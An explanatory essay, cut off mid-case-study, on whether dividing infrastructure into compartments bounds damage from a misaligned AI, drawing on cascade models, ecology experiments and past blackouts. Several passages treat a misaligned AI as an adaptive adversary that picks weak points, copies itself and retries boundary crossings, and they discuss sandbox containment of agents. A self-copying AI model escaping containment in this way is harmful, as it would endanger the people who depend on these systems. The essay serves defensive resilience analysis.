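# Can dividing infrastructure into compartments limit the damage from one misaligned AI system?

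## What it would mean to limit the damage

Infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that the rest of society depends on, such as power grids, water supply, telephone networks, payment systems and the data centres behind most software. Each system connects many sites, so one power station can supply a distant city and one control room can run a hundred substations, but problems can spread through these connections too. Engineers therefore often divide infrastructure into compartments, which are parts that have few, controlled connections to the rest and can run without it, at least temporarily. A boundary is anything that restricts passage between compartments, such as a firewall between two computer networks, an open breaker on a power line, a physical gap or a legal separation between two companies. Power grid engineers also practise islanding, which means splitting a grid into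 parts that each balance their own supply and demand.

One purpose of division is to stop cascades, which are sequences of failures in which each failure helps to cause the next. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, uses the word more narrowly. PS-Wiki's *Cascading* reproduces its definition, which covers only uncontrolled losses that "cannot be restrained from sequentially spreading beyond an area predetermined by studies". A failure that stays within the area planners worked out in advance is therefore not a cascade. A European usage, which appears in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, requires the disruption to spread from one infrastructure to another, as when a power failure shuts down a telephone network.

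A misaligned AI system is one that pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation among the causes of dangerous behaviour that require no malice. Interest in limiting the harm from such systems has grown because prevention looks unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, predicts that risk management will fail to prevent some AI incidents and lists stronger critical infrastructure among the ways to withstand them. For much the same reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes societal resilience a fourth area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control.

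How much division would help is unsettled. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists as an open question why some cascades stop by themselves and others spread catastrophically. Most evidence on cascades also comes from accidents, whereas a capable AI system may act as an adaptive adversary, one that chooses where to strike after seeing the design and changes course when a route closes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial incidents from a "cascade event", a runaway failure among loosely coupled AI systems that no system's strategy drives. It grades adversarial incidents by how capable the AI system is and how deeply it sits in critical infrastructure.

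### What bulkheads can promise

A ship's hull is a familiar example of compartmentalization. Watertight walls, or bulkheads, divide the hull so that a hole floods one section and the ship stays afloat. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Observations*, the builders of the *Titanic* spaced her bulkheads so that she would float with any two compartments open to the sea. She would have floated even with the four forward compartments full, but the collision also flooded the forward boiler room. With five compartments full, the bow sank far enough for water to flow over the next bulkhead into the next boiler room, then over each bulkhead after that until the ship went down.

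The compartments could limit the damage only if it stayed within what the builders had assumed. If one more compartment flooded than the ship could bear, the whole ship would sink. The Inquiry's *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation* also reported that the ship would have survived the flooding known for certain if one particular bulkhead had reached a higher deck. Once the ship was certain to sink, closed watertight doors no longer helped. The Inquiry thought she would probably have floated somewhat longer with them open, because water would have run aft and kept the bow up a little.

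### A bound, an average and a probability

A bound is an upper limit on damage that holds whatever happens inside a compartment. Let D be the share of an infrastructure's value that an incident destroys or disables, and consider a set of incidents, such as all those that begin at a single site. A number B is a bound for that set if D ≤ B in every incident in it, however unlikely. A bound differs from expected damage, which is the average of D weighted by each incident's probability, and from the chance of disaster, which is the probability that D exceeds some threshold, such as half the infrastructure's value.

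Suppose an infrastructure has 1,000 equally valuable sites. If they are all connected, an incident that begins at one site may reach all 1,000. If they are instead divided into 20 compartments of 50 with perfect boundaries, the incident can destroy at most the 50 sites in its own compartment, or 5% of the total. Setting this limit doesn't require an estimate of how likely the incident is, or how clever or fast its cause is. That is useful for AI because nobody has good statistics on how future systems will behave. But the 5% limit assumes that the incident starts at only one site. If it starts in two compartments, the loss can reach 10%, and if it starts in all 20, every site can be lost.

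A lower average loss is no substitute for a limit on the worst case. Suppose one design loses exactly 5% in every incident, while a rival loses 1% in 98 incidents out of 100 and everything in the other two. The rival's expected damage is lower, at 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%, but it can still lose everything. Making the total losses ten times rarer would cut the average to about 1.2% without changing the worst case. An operator who faced only random faults might reasonably choose the rival, but the average is of very little use against an opponent who can cause the rare case on purpose.

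Shipping regulators have used both approaches. The International Maritime Organization's *Damage Stability* describes the older international rules as deterministic, meaning that a ship had to stay afloat and stable after a specified compartment or group of compartments flooded. Amendments that the organization adopted in 2006 use probabilities instead. Naval architects calculate an index A = Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a given compartment or group floods and sᵢ is the probability that the ship survives it, and A must reach a required value R. On that formula alone, a ship could pass even if flooding one combination of compartments would certainly sink it, as long as that combination was unlikely enough. That seems sensible for collisions at sea, because nobody deliberately aims them at the weakest combination.

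Designers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) have begun to claim strict bounds on the damage an agent can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "blast radius control", in which nested layers restrict the agent: a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software), then limits on files, network access, the rate of requests and spending. According to the paper, the coding agent Codex CLI can run in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox "guarantees bounded damage". That guarantee holds only while the sandbox works, and tighter containment makes the agent less capable, as the paper acknowledges.

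### Damage that spreads and service that stops

Dividing infrastructure into compartments leaves fewer paths for harm that spreads from site to site, such as malicious code that copies itself or an overload that shifts from a failed power line onto its neighbours. It also worsens loss of service, because a site in perfect order can still be useless if separation cuts it off from the electricity, data or supplies it needs.

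In the example of 1,000 sites, suppose one compartment contains the power station that feeds five others. An incident destroys all 50 sites in that compartment but does not spread beyond it. The destruction stays within the 5% limit, but another 250 sites lose power, so the total loss is 30%. Loss of service stays within 5% only if every compartment can run alone for as long as repairs take. Backup supplies that last eight hours maintain that limit for only eight hours.

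In *What is a cell-based architecture?*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes splitting a service into independent "cells", much as bulkheads divide a ship. If ten cells share 100 requests equally, the failure of one cell leaves 90 requests unaffected. However, a common router directs every request to its cell, and a common control plane creates and removes the cells. Both are shared dependencies, meaning services, suppliers or components that several compartments rely on, and the 90% figure does not account for their failure.

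Defenders sometimes cut off service themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers shutting down power and production to fight a hostile AI system, even if the collateral damage is catastrophic, in order to avert something worse. A count of damage that left out the effects of the shutdown would make this response look harmless.

### Simon and Perrow

The theory of dividing systems into parts goes back at least to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which sought to explain why complex things so often consist of parts within parts. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One assembles each watch in a single run and loses all the work on it whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one in hand. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon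 estimated, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Subassemblies limit the loss from each interruption, but the interruptions in this example are random and nobody intends them to do damage.

Simon also described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example was a building with perfect outer insulation and good but imperfect walls between rooms. After several hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but may still differ a great deal between rooms. After several days, it is nearly the same everywhere. Similar divisions in infrastructure would delay the spread of damage but not stop it. Network researchers now use a related measure, modularity, for the degree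 to which a network's connections lie inside groups rather than between them. High modularity does not bound the damage either, because some connections between groups remain.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out a theory of accidents in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, explains that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which lets small failures combine in unforeseen ways. The other is tight coupling, which lets failures cascade because the process allows no delay, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators could easily have handled any one of four failures, but they could not handle all four together. Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous of these systems, shrink them,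 or redesign them with looser coupling, but acknowledged that tight coupling is often the cheapest way to run a plant.

Perrow (2007), in *The Next Catastrophe*, extended the argument to natural disasters and terrorism, and was more hopeful about the loss of efficiency. He argued that society should "shrink the targets", and that breaking up the concentrated electricity industry would "uncouple the vulnerabilities and barely decrease efficiency". Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, admired the book but found that readers have to search for what shrinking a target means, and that several of its proposals have little to do with size. This complaint matters for infrastructure because splitting one electricity company into ten changes who owns the lines but adds no breakers to separate them physically.

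Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was too pessimistic. They said he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and overlooked simpler designs with looser coupling. They pointed to air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors and carefully limited how aircraft are handed over between them. These compartments work every day, although they were built for honest mistakes by controllers and pilots.

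### Seven premises

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from a local failure to a global catastrophe needs its own argument, and that blocking one route leaves others to examine. The claim that compartments limit the damage rests on seven premises, and each of them also needs its own argument.

1. *Damage travels along connections.* Harm reaches a new site only through some link, whether a wire, a data line, a supplier or a person.
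2. *Division keeps it local.* With fewer links between groups of sites, a failure tends to stay in the group where it began.
3. *The divided system works well enough for its operators to keep it.* If separation costs too much, they will reconnect the parts.
4. *The limit survives an opponent who chooses where to strike.* It must hold for the worst starting point as well as the typical one.
5. *The boundaries hold.* The leak probability, which is the chance that harm in one compartment crosses into a given other compartment, is zero in the example of 1,000 sites; real boundaries may leak.
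6. *The AI system and its effects stay within one compartment.* This excludes common-mode failure, in which several separate systems fail at once because they share a cause, such as copies of one AI model.
7. *Where separation depends on an emergency cut, the cut comes in time.* A breaker that opens after the harm has passed protects nothing.

A strict bound requires all of these conditions except the last, which is unnecessary if the compartments are always separate. The third condition affects how long the bound lasts. A divided grid with perfect boundaries has its 5% bound today even if service is very poor, but it will lose that bound once the operators give up and reconnect the compartments.

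Reducing the damage requires much less than capping it. Damage has to spread mainly along connections, division has to keep it local often enough, and operators have to keep the system divided, with losses of service smaller than the savings. Boundaries may sometimes fail, and connections may sometimes be cut late. Suppose every incident in the undivided system destroys all 1,000 sites. After the system is divided into twenty equal compartments, the AI system stays in one compartment in nine incidents out of ten and reaches all twenty in the tenth. Expected damage falls from 100% to 14.5%, but the worst case is still the loss of everything. If the incidents are accidents, this gain does not depend on the premise about a choosing opponent. If an adaptive adversary causes them, the gain lasts only while the adversary cannot make spread to all twenty compartments the usual outcome.

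## How failures spread and when division stops them

The first two premises are that damage travels along connections and that division keeps it local. Whether the second is true depends on how one failure causes the next, and network researchers have modelled at least four mechanisms. In contagion, a single failed site can bring down another through contact, as with a computer virus. In a threshold cascade, a site fails only after enough of its neighbours have failed. In a load cascade, a failed site's work shifts to its neighbours and may overload them. In mutual dependence, two networks need each other to function, so failures pass back and forth between them. Cutting links between groups of sites always hinders contagion, but its effect on the other three is mixed.

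Researchers in this field represent an infrastructure as nodes (sites or pieces of equipment) joined by links. They use the term "module" for a group of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. Unlike a compartment, a module need not be able to run alone.

### Contagion and the leak threshold

The earlier example of 1,000 sites in 20 compartments had perfect boundaries. Suppose instead that they leak. Harm that enters a compartment destroys all 50 sites in it and then has the same leak probability, q, of crossing into each of the other 19. The first compartment therefore passes the harm to R = 19q others on average. If q is 0.02, R is 0.38. Each newly hit compartment passes the harm to about 0.38 more, and so on, which makes the expected number of compartments hit

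1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/0.62 ≈ 1.6.

That is about 8% of all sites, against 5% with perfect boundaries. In 68% of incidents (0.98¹⁹), nothing leaves the first compartment at all.

The sum is finite only if R is below 1. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) gives the general rule that a cascade dies out if each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average, and may continue indefinitely if it causes more than one. Here R reaches 1 at q = 1/19, or about 5.3%. Below that threshold, losses grow faster than the leak probability, so doubling q from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the expected loss from 8% to about 21%. Above it, a cascade can spread through most of the system. At q = 0.1, R is 1.9, and the cascade has only about a 21% chance of dying out early. Otherwise it reaches most of the 20 compartments.

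These figures use a branching process, an approximation which assumes that every failed compartment still has 19 untouched compartments to infect. Some of the 19 have already failed, so the formula overstates the loss. The error is small at q = 0.02 but large near the threshold, where the formula gives an infinite loss even though the system has only 20 compartments.

The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, which matters much more for the worst case than for the expected loss. With independent leaks at q = 0.02, the chance of losing all 20 compartments is below two in a billion. Suppose instead that every boundary uses the same firewall, and that there is a 2% chance of a flaw that lets the harm through all of them. The leak probability between any two compartments is still 2%, and the expected loss is slightly lower, at 1.38 compartments, but the chance of losing everything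 rises to 2%. In both cases, the strict upper bound on the loss is all 20 compartments, because any leak probability above zero leaves some chance of total loss.

Finer division does not always help. If the operators split the same 1,000 sites into 100 compartments of ten and the leak probability q stays at 0.02, R rises to 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, well above the threshold of 1, because each compartment now has 99 others to infect. Limiting the number of connections between compartments would work better. If each compartment links to only four others, R cannot exceed 4q, and cascades die out at any leak probability below 25%.

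### Failures that need several failed neighbours

Some sites can survive the loss of one neighbour but not of many, like a factory that can replace one supplier but not five. Duncan Watts proposed a rule for such cases in 2002. In the version given in *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (Snyder, Cai and D'Souza, 2020), a node changes state once the share of its neighbours that have changed passes a threshold θ, and it never changes back. Researchers mostly apply the rule to the spread of opinions or information, but it can describe failures equally well.

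Links to healthy neighbours now give protection, which they never do in contagion. Suppose an infrastructure has two compartments of equal size, each site has twenty links, and a site fails once more than six of its neighbours have failed (θ = 0.3). An accident disables half the sites in the first compartment, or 25% of the total. If we treat every site as average, the outcome depends on how many of the twenty links cross the boundary:

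| Links that cross, out of 20 | Failed neighbours of a working site in the first compartment | Failed neighbours of a site in the second compartment | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8, so it fails | 4, so it survives | 50% |
| 7 | 6.5, so it fails | 7 once the first compartment is down, so it fails | 100% |
| 10 | 5, so it survives | 5, so it survives | 25% |

With four crossing links, the first compartment is so densely connected internally that the accident destroys all of it, but too few links reach the second compartment to make it fail too. With ten, each working site has enough healthy neighbours across the boundary to survive, so the cascade never starts. The intermediate design is the worst because the first compartment is still densely connected enough to fail completely and has enough links to the second to make both fail.

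Nematzadeh and colleagues, whose model Snyder and colleagues extend, found the same pattern in simulations and in an analytical approximation. They started cascades in one module and varied the share of links between the two modules in the system. For certain sizes of the initial failure, the cascade covered the whole system only when that share was in a middle range. Otherwise, it stayed in the module where it began. *Network modularity controls the speed of information diffusion* reports a related result from simulations of the same threshold rule. Diffusion was always most efficient at some intermediate degree of modularity, which an infrastructure designer would therefore want to avoid.

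So a small failure can start a threshold cascade more easily in a divided network than in a well-mixed one. But the well-mixed network loses this advantage when the initial failure is larger. If the accident in the example had disabled 70% of the first compartment instead of half, the design with ten crossing links would have lost everything, because every site in both compartments would have had seven failed neighbours. The design with four crossing links would still have lost only 50%. It is the only one of the three designs that limits how far an accident that begins in one compartment can spread.

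Snyder and colleagues also compared cascades that start at random nodes with cascades that start at the nodes with the most links. Starting at the best-connected nodes set off a cascade inside the first module with fewer initial failures, but the cascade needed the same critical level of links between modules to cross into another. They proved that this level doesn't depend on the starting nodes when modules have the same distribution of links per node, and found support for the result in simulations of a ring of modules. When two modules differed, the critical level depended mainly on the structure of the receiving module. If real failures follow this rule, operators can protect a compartment through its own incoming links and internal structure, without knowing which of a neighbour's sites will fail first.

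### Load that moves to the neighbours

When a line in a power grid fails, the current it carried has to flow through other lines. Physicists often study such shifts with the sandpile model, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Grains of sand, representing load, fall one at a time on randomly chosen nodes. When a node holds more than its capacity, it topples and sheds its grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. This produces many small cascades and a few enormous ones.

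Brummitt and colleagues used this model to ask how many links two networks should have between them. Each network had 2,000 nodes, and each node had three links inside its own network. Each node also had a probability p of having one link to the other network, so p measures how interconnected the two are. A node's capacity equalled its number of links, and a toppling node shed one grain along each link. A grain had a 1% chance of vanishing whenever it moved, which kept the networks from filling up. They dropped two million grains and counted large cascades, defined as those with more than 1,000 topplings, half the number of nodes in one network.

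As p, the level of connection between the networks, rose from 0.0005 to about 0.075, the chance of a large cascade in a given network fell by 70%. At higher values of p, that chance rose again. Large cascades were therefore more likely in a network that was almost completely isolated than in one with a few links to others.

This happens because load cascades are at the threshold from the contagion example. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average, so R is 1 and nothing reliably stops a cascade. Links to the other network divert part of the load. With three internal links per node, each toppling causes on average 1 − p/4 further topplings in the same network and p/4 in the other. At p = 0.075 these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. The total is still 1, but the network where the cascade began is now slightly below the threshold. The load that leaves usually does no harm,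 because most cascades are small and the other network absorbs it.

With too many links, this advantage disappears for two reasons. First, diverted load can return more easily, and load from cascades that began on the other side can cross more easily too. Second, each new link raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the system holds more sand that a large cascade can spread.

The best number of links also depends on which cascades the owner most wants to prevent. Small cascades, of up to about 50 topplings, became steadily more common as p increased from 0. An owner who focused on minimizing small failures would therefore isolate the grid and get more of the rare large ones. Brummitt and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for a big one.

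Adding links between the two networks made the largest cascades across both of them bigger, mostly because the new links added capacity. When the researchers converted internal links into external ones instead of adding new links, the largest cascades did not grow significantly. The increase was fairly small even with new links, but the researchers note that real companies usually build new connections and seldom reroute old ones. Each owner may therefore add links to protect its own grid and, in doing so, make the region's worst blackout larger.

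The owners may also disagree about the best value of p. When nodes in one network had three internal links and nodes in the other had four, the best p was about 0.05 for the lower-capacity network and 0.3 for the higher-capacity one. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They compared the real layout with one version that had no links between the grids and another that had sixteen. Again, the largest cascades in the grid they examined shrank as links were added.

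The eventual rise in large cascades at high p is less general than the initial fall. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, repeated the exercise with networks in which a few hubs have very many links. Some coupling again reduced large cascades in each network, but whether they became more common again depended on the wiring. When the hubs within each network mostly linked to other hubs, random links between the two networks brought the large cascades back, whereas hub-to-hub links between the networks kept the frequency of large cascades roughly constant. In every version, more links between the networks still made cascades across the whole system more likely.

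These results are consistent with the argument for a strict bound. A single cascade can take down at most one of two unlinked networks, but even a few links between them make it possible to lose both. The 5% bound in the running example already includes the loss of the whole compartment where the incident starts, so more frequent large failures inside compartments raise the average loss but not the bound.

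Spare capacity can also slow load cascades. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews a model in which each node can carry (1 + α) times its normal load. When all the nodes in one geographic area fail at once, the overload spreads outward at a nearly constant speed. A larger α lowers that speed, which leaves more time to respond. In the sandpile model, by contrast, extra capacity soon fills with extra load. Real grids could behave either way, depending on whether their owners keep new capacity in reserve or sell it.

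### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled such a pair in 2010, and Valdez and colleagues describe how failures spread in that model. Each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and if either fails, so does the other. The cascade starts when a random share of A's nodes fails. This breaks A into pieces, and the model counts every node outside the largest piece as failed too. Every failed node's partner in B then fails, which breaks B into pieces. The nodes outside B's largest piece also fail, along with their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes break off.

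The outcome is much more abrupt than in a single network. Let p now be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and let k be the average number of links per node inside each network. For large random networks, the share P that is still working at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node is connected to the largest piece of one network. It is squared because a working node needs such a connection in both networks. For a single network, the same equation holds without the square. If k = 4, the large connected piece of a single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears once 75% have failed. The mutually dependent pair collapses once about 39% have failed, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost zero.

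Near the collapse, the working part shrinks very slowly for a period before the decline accelerates. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a small intervention during this period could stop the cascade if someone recognizes what is happening.

Division helps here if both networks are divided in the same places. If the power equipment in each compartment depends only on communication equipment in the same compartment, failures can pass back and forth between the two networks without leaving the compartment. If dependencies cross compartments, dividing only the power grid achieves little, because a failure can leave through the communication network and return to the grid somewhere else. Extra dependencies bring no benefit like the one that a few links gave in the sandpile model. Brummitt and colleagues note that in studies of this mechanism, the risk rose steadily with interdependence.

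In the model, any node cut off from the largest connected piece also fails, even if nothing in its own piece is broken. Dividing the network would therefore only add damage. Treating cut-off sites as lost is right for a substation with no generator of its own, but wrong for a part of a grid that has been successfully islanded.

*Resilience of modular complex networks* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2018) applies the same criterion, membership of the largest connected piece, to a single network made of modules. When nodes fail at random, the point at which the network falls apart depends only on the average number of links per node, so dividing it into modules makes no difference. This result does not support the premise that division keeps damage local, but the model covers only how a network breaks up, not how failures spread from node to node.

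Modules mattered a great deal when failures struck the connecting nodes, which have links to other modules. Networks with few modules broke apart abruptly once the connecting nodes were gone, but the modules themselves stayed almost intact. Networks with many modules broke down after losing only a fraction of their connecting nodes, because so many nodes had outside links that losing them also damaged the modules. When nodes had four links on average, the change from the first pattern to the second came when about 1.07 of the four led outside the module. At that point, about two-thirds of all nodes have at least one outside link, far more than a designer of compartments would allow.

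The abrupt case therefore applies to an infrastructure with few, controlled connections. If every module can run alone, losing the connecting nodes resembles a successful emergency separation. If the modules need each other, a few failures can stop service everywhere, and an attacker might aim for that. Shai and colleagues also note that defenders can prevent an epidemic with little effort by protecting the connecting nodes against infection.

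### The springtail experiment

All of this is theory, and until 2017 nobody had tested in a controlled experiment whether modules contain damage. Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Network Modularity on the Spread of Perturbation Impact*, tested this with springtails, which are tiny soil arthropods. The animals lived in small patches joined by passages that were arranged to divide the patches into modules. Yirka (2017), in *Theory of modularity limiting disturbance effects found to be sound using springtails*, shows a network with four modules and reports that every patch started with the same number of animals. The researchers let the populations settle, removed animals from one patch, and measured the effects on the other patches.

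An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), adds some detail. Hundreds of springtails moved freely between patches. The researchers severely reduced the population of one patch and used image-recognition software to count the animals before and after. Because a disturbance might fade with distance even if modules had no effect, they compared patches that were the same number of steps from the disturbed one. Patches in the disturbed patch's module ended up with fewer animals than those outside it.

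In the highly modular networks, the disturbance stayed within the module where it began. This is the best direct evidence that division keeps damage local, because the experimenters controlled both the network and the disturbance.

Modularity also appeared to have a drawback. In computer simulations of the system, modular networks held smaller populations than less modular ones when nothing disturbed them, presumably because animals had fewer passages through which to recolonize patches. Even a small local disturbance reversed the ranking. The evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence for containment, because it comes from the simulations, and in the 2014 abstract the team had reported no trend in the total number of animals as modularity changed. Sales-Pardo (2017), in *The Importance of Being Modular*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, treats the drawback as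 real and consistent with theory. In divided infrastructure, operators similarly give up some of the benefits of trading and sharing on ordinary days.

Later work outside the laboratory gave similar results. In *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) built three copies of a three-module network on a seashore. The nodes were plots of intact seaweed canopy, linked by strips of thinned canopy. They cleared four plots in one module so that algal turf, a low mat of competing algae, could take hold and spread along the strips. The turf invaded mainly the untouched plots in the same module. *Understanding resilience and stability in complex ecological networks*, a doctoral thesis that covers this experiment and another in seagrass meadows, concludes that modularity slowed the turf's spread to other modules and that modular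 networks resisted it better than random ones. These findings show a delay and a lower average spread, but neither experiment establishes a limit that the turf could never pass.

### From insects and sandpiles to infrastructure

The experiments and models support the second premise under certain conditions, but they cannot test the first. In each model, failures can travel only along the links built into it, and the springtails could move only along the connections in their apparatus. The results therefore show what division does if damage travels along connections, but not how often real damage occurs in some other way, such as through a common-mode failure.

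Ecologists are cautious about how far the springtail result extends even within ecology. Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, explains that the experiment used connected habitats as a surrogate for other ecological networks, such as food webs, because those are hard to manipulate. Sales-Pardo applies the idea much more widely, to systems such as power grids and economies. I would place the experiment's relevance somewhere between the two. A shortage of animals spread through the springtail network, which is more like a shortage of fuel or spare parts than an overload or a computer virus. The turf is closer to a virus, since it grows from plot to plot. But neither disturbance could spread in a different way when a passage was narrow, and the researchers chose in advance how to disturb each network.

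Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that the sandpile model does not obey Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current flows. In a real grid, losing one line changes the flow on many others at once, so the next overload may be far away rather than on a neighbouring line. They argue that the model still closely resembles some engineers' models of blackouts, and that real blackout sizes follow a similar pattern of many small events and a few very large ones. These similarities support using the model to study why large cascades happen, but they give much less reason to trust 0.075 as a target for a real power grid.

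Even models with realistic electrical laws can give different results for identical networks, depending on a seemingly minor choice about the order of events. In their review, Valdez and colleagues describe models that remove one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the currents after each removal. These produce blackouts of all sizes. Similar models that remove every overloaded line at once produce mostly very small or very large blackouts. Valdez and colleagues therefore warn that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms but do not make precise predictions for particular systems.

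Failures in real infrastructure also spread by several mechanisms, and a design that suits one can be wrong for another. Power links let neighbouring grids absorb each other's overloads, but a data connection that comes with them may carry malicious code. It makes sense to treat the two kinds of link separately, for example by keeping a power line between two compartments while removing the shared computer network that controls both ends. None of the models above can represent this option, because each gives the links between modules only one function.

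Contagion is probably the closest of the four mechanisms to a misaligned AI system that spreads by copying itself. In contagion, how far a failure spreads depends almost entirely on the leak probability. The calculation treated this probability as fixed for each boundary, but a system that fails to cross may be able to try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, three attempts at each boundary raise the leak probability to 5.9%, above the 5.3% threshold.

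## What blackouts and computer attacks show about separation

In a large power grid, the generators turn in step, so a disturbance in one region can reach the others within seconds. Devices called protective relays disconnect a line or generator when electrical readings suggest danger. They are meant to protect equipment, but when many act at once they can split the grid into parts. This happened in three large blackouts that official investigators have reconstructed almost second by second. Each time, the split helped keep the disturbance from spreading further but left some parts without enough power. Two computer attacks, in 2017 and 2025, show what separation did when someone meant to cause damage.

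### North America, 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, power line failures in Ohio grew into a blackout across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

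The main cascade lasted about six minutes. As lines failed, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to take longer routes, and large surges swung back and forth around Lake Erie. Relays reacted to the surges as they would to short circuits and opened one line after another. Long lines generally opened first because of how engineers had set their relays. By 16:10:45, the openings had cut off the north-east from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, without any operator ordering the split. The area south and west of the split suffered no serious effects.

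Separation therefore protected a very large area, but nobody had planned where the boundary would run. After a blackout in 1965, utilities had connected New York City more closely to northern New Jersey to make the supply more reliable. This moved the grid's weak points outward, beyond both areas. When the grid split in 2003, it broke to the west and south of northern New Jersey's cities, which left them connected to New York as its grid collapsed.

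Québec's grid had a permanent boundary because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which carry power between two grids without requiring their generators to turn in step. The surges hardly affected it, but the blackout did reach a small part of the province's load that ordinary alternating-current lines connected directly to Ontario. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a controlled comparison, because the same disturbance reached two kinds of connection in one province. The Task Force also noted, as a drawback, that direct-current links don't provide instant help when a power station fails unexpectedly.

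The investigators found no way that the other regions could have protected themselves by cutting their connections early. No warning sign appeared in time to trigger the cuts, and cutting the lines could have set off swings as damaging as the ones it was meant to avoid. The investigators were more hopeful about shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before one key line failed might have prevented the whole cascade.

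### Europe, 4 November 2006

Three years later, the grid of continental Europe split into three. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, the association of the continent's grid operators, traces the split to northern Germany. The operator E.ON Netz had switched off a major line at a shipyard's request, which pushed more power onto another line. Half an hour later, its staff changed the connections in a substation to reduce the current on the second line. They expected it to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 and the line disconnected, and the grid split fifteen seconds later.

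The western piece had been importing about 9,000 MW from the east. When that supply stopped, the grid's frequency dropped, and nearly 11,000 MW of generation there disconnected too. Much of it came from wind farms and other small plants that did not have to meet the same standards as large ones. Automatic systems then cut off 17,000 MW of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power. Only about 9,000 MW of that cut made up for the missing imports. The rest made up for the generators that had disconnected. Operators rejoined the three pieces within 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in under two hours.

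UCTE credits the speed of the split with sparing equipment from mechanical damage, and the automatic measures in each country with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. But the split also created the shortage in the west. It protected some things and harmed others, and the result depended largely on how each piece coped alone. The same was true of the pieces that formed in 2003:

| Piece of the grid | Balance when it separated | Outcome |
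|---|---|---|
| New England and the Canadian Maritimes, 2003 | Close to balance | Most areas kept power, after operators shed about 500 MW |
| Western New York, 2003 | Surplus from large hydroelectric stations | Kept about half its load and became the base for restoring New York and Ontario |
| Eastern New York, 2003 | Shortage | Mostly blacked out, although New York City's utility automatically shed over 40% of its load |
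| Ontario, 2003 | Shortage | Lost 22,500 MW of load, including Toronto and Ottawa |
| Western Europe, 2006 | Shortage of about 5% of demand | Kept running after shedding about 9% |
| North-eastern Europe, 2006 | Surplus of about 17% of generation | Kept running, but overloaded lines created a danger of another split |
| South-eastern Europe, 2006 | Shortage of about 3% of demand | Kept running without shedding any load |

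Most pieces with a surplus or a small shortage of power survived, and most with a large shortage did not. The Task Force thought eastern New York might have recovered its balance if it had separated slowly and with more generators running. Of the generating units that shut down in the 2003 blackout, 84% did so after the pieces had formed. Some had protective settings that shut them down too early, or that engineers had not coordinated with the load shedding meant to save them.

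Most of these pieces were not compartments in the sense used here, because nobody had prepared them to run alone. The 1977 New York City blackout had already shown the danger. The city lost its outside connections one by one over about an hour, then went dark because its own power stations could not meet demand.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

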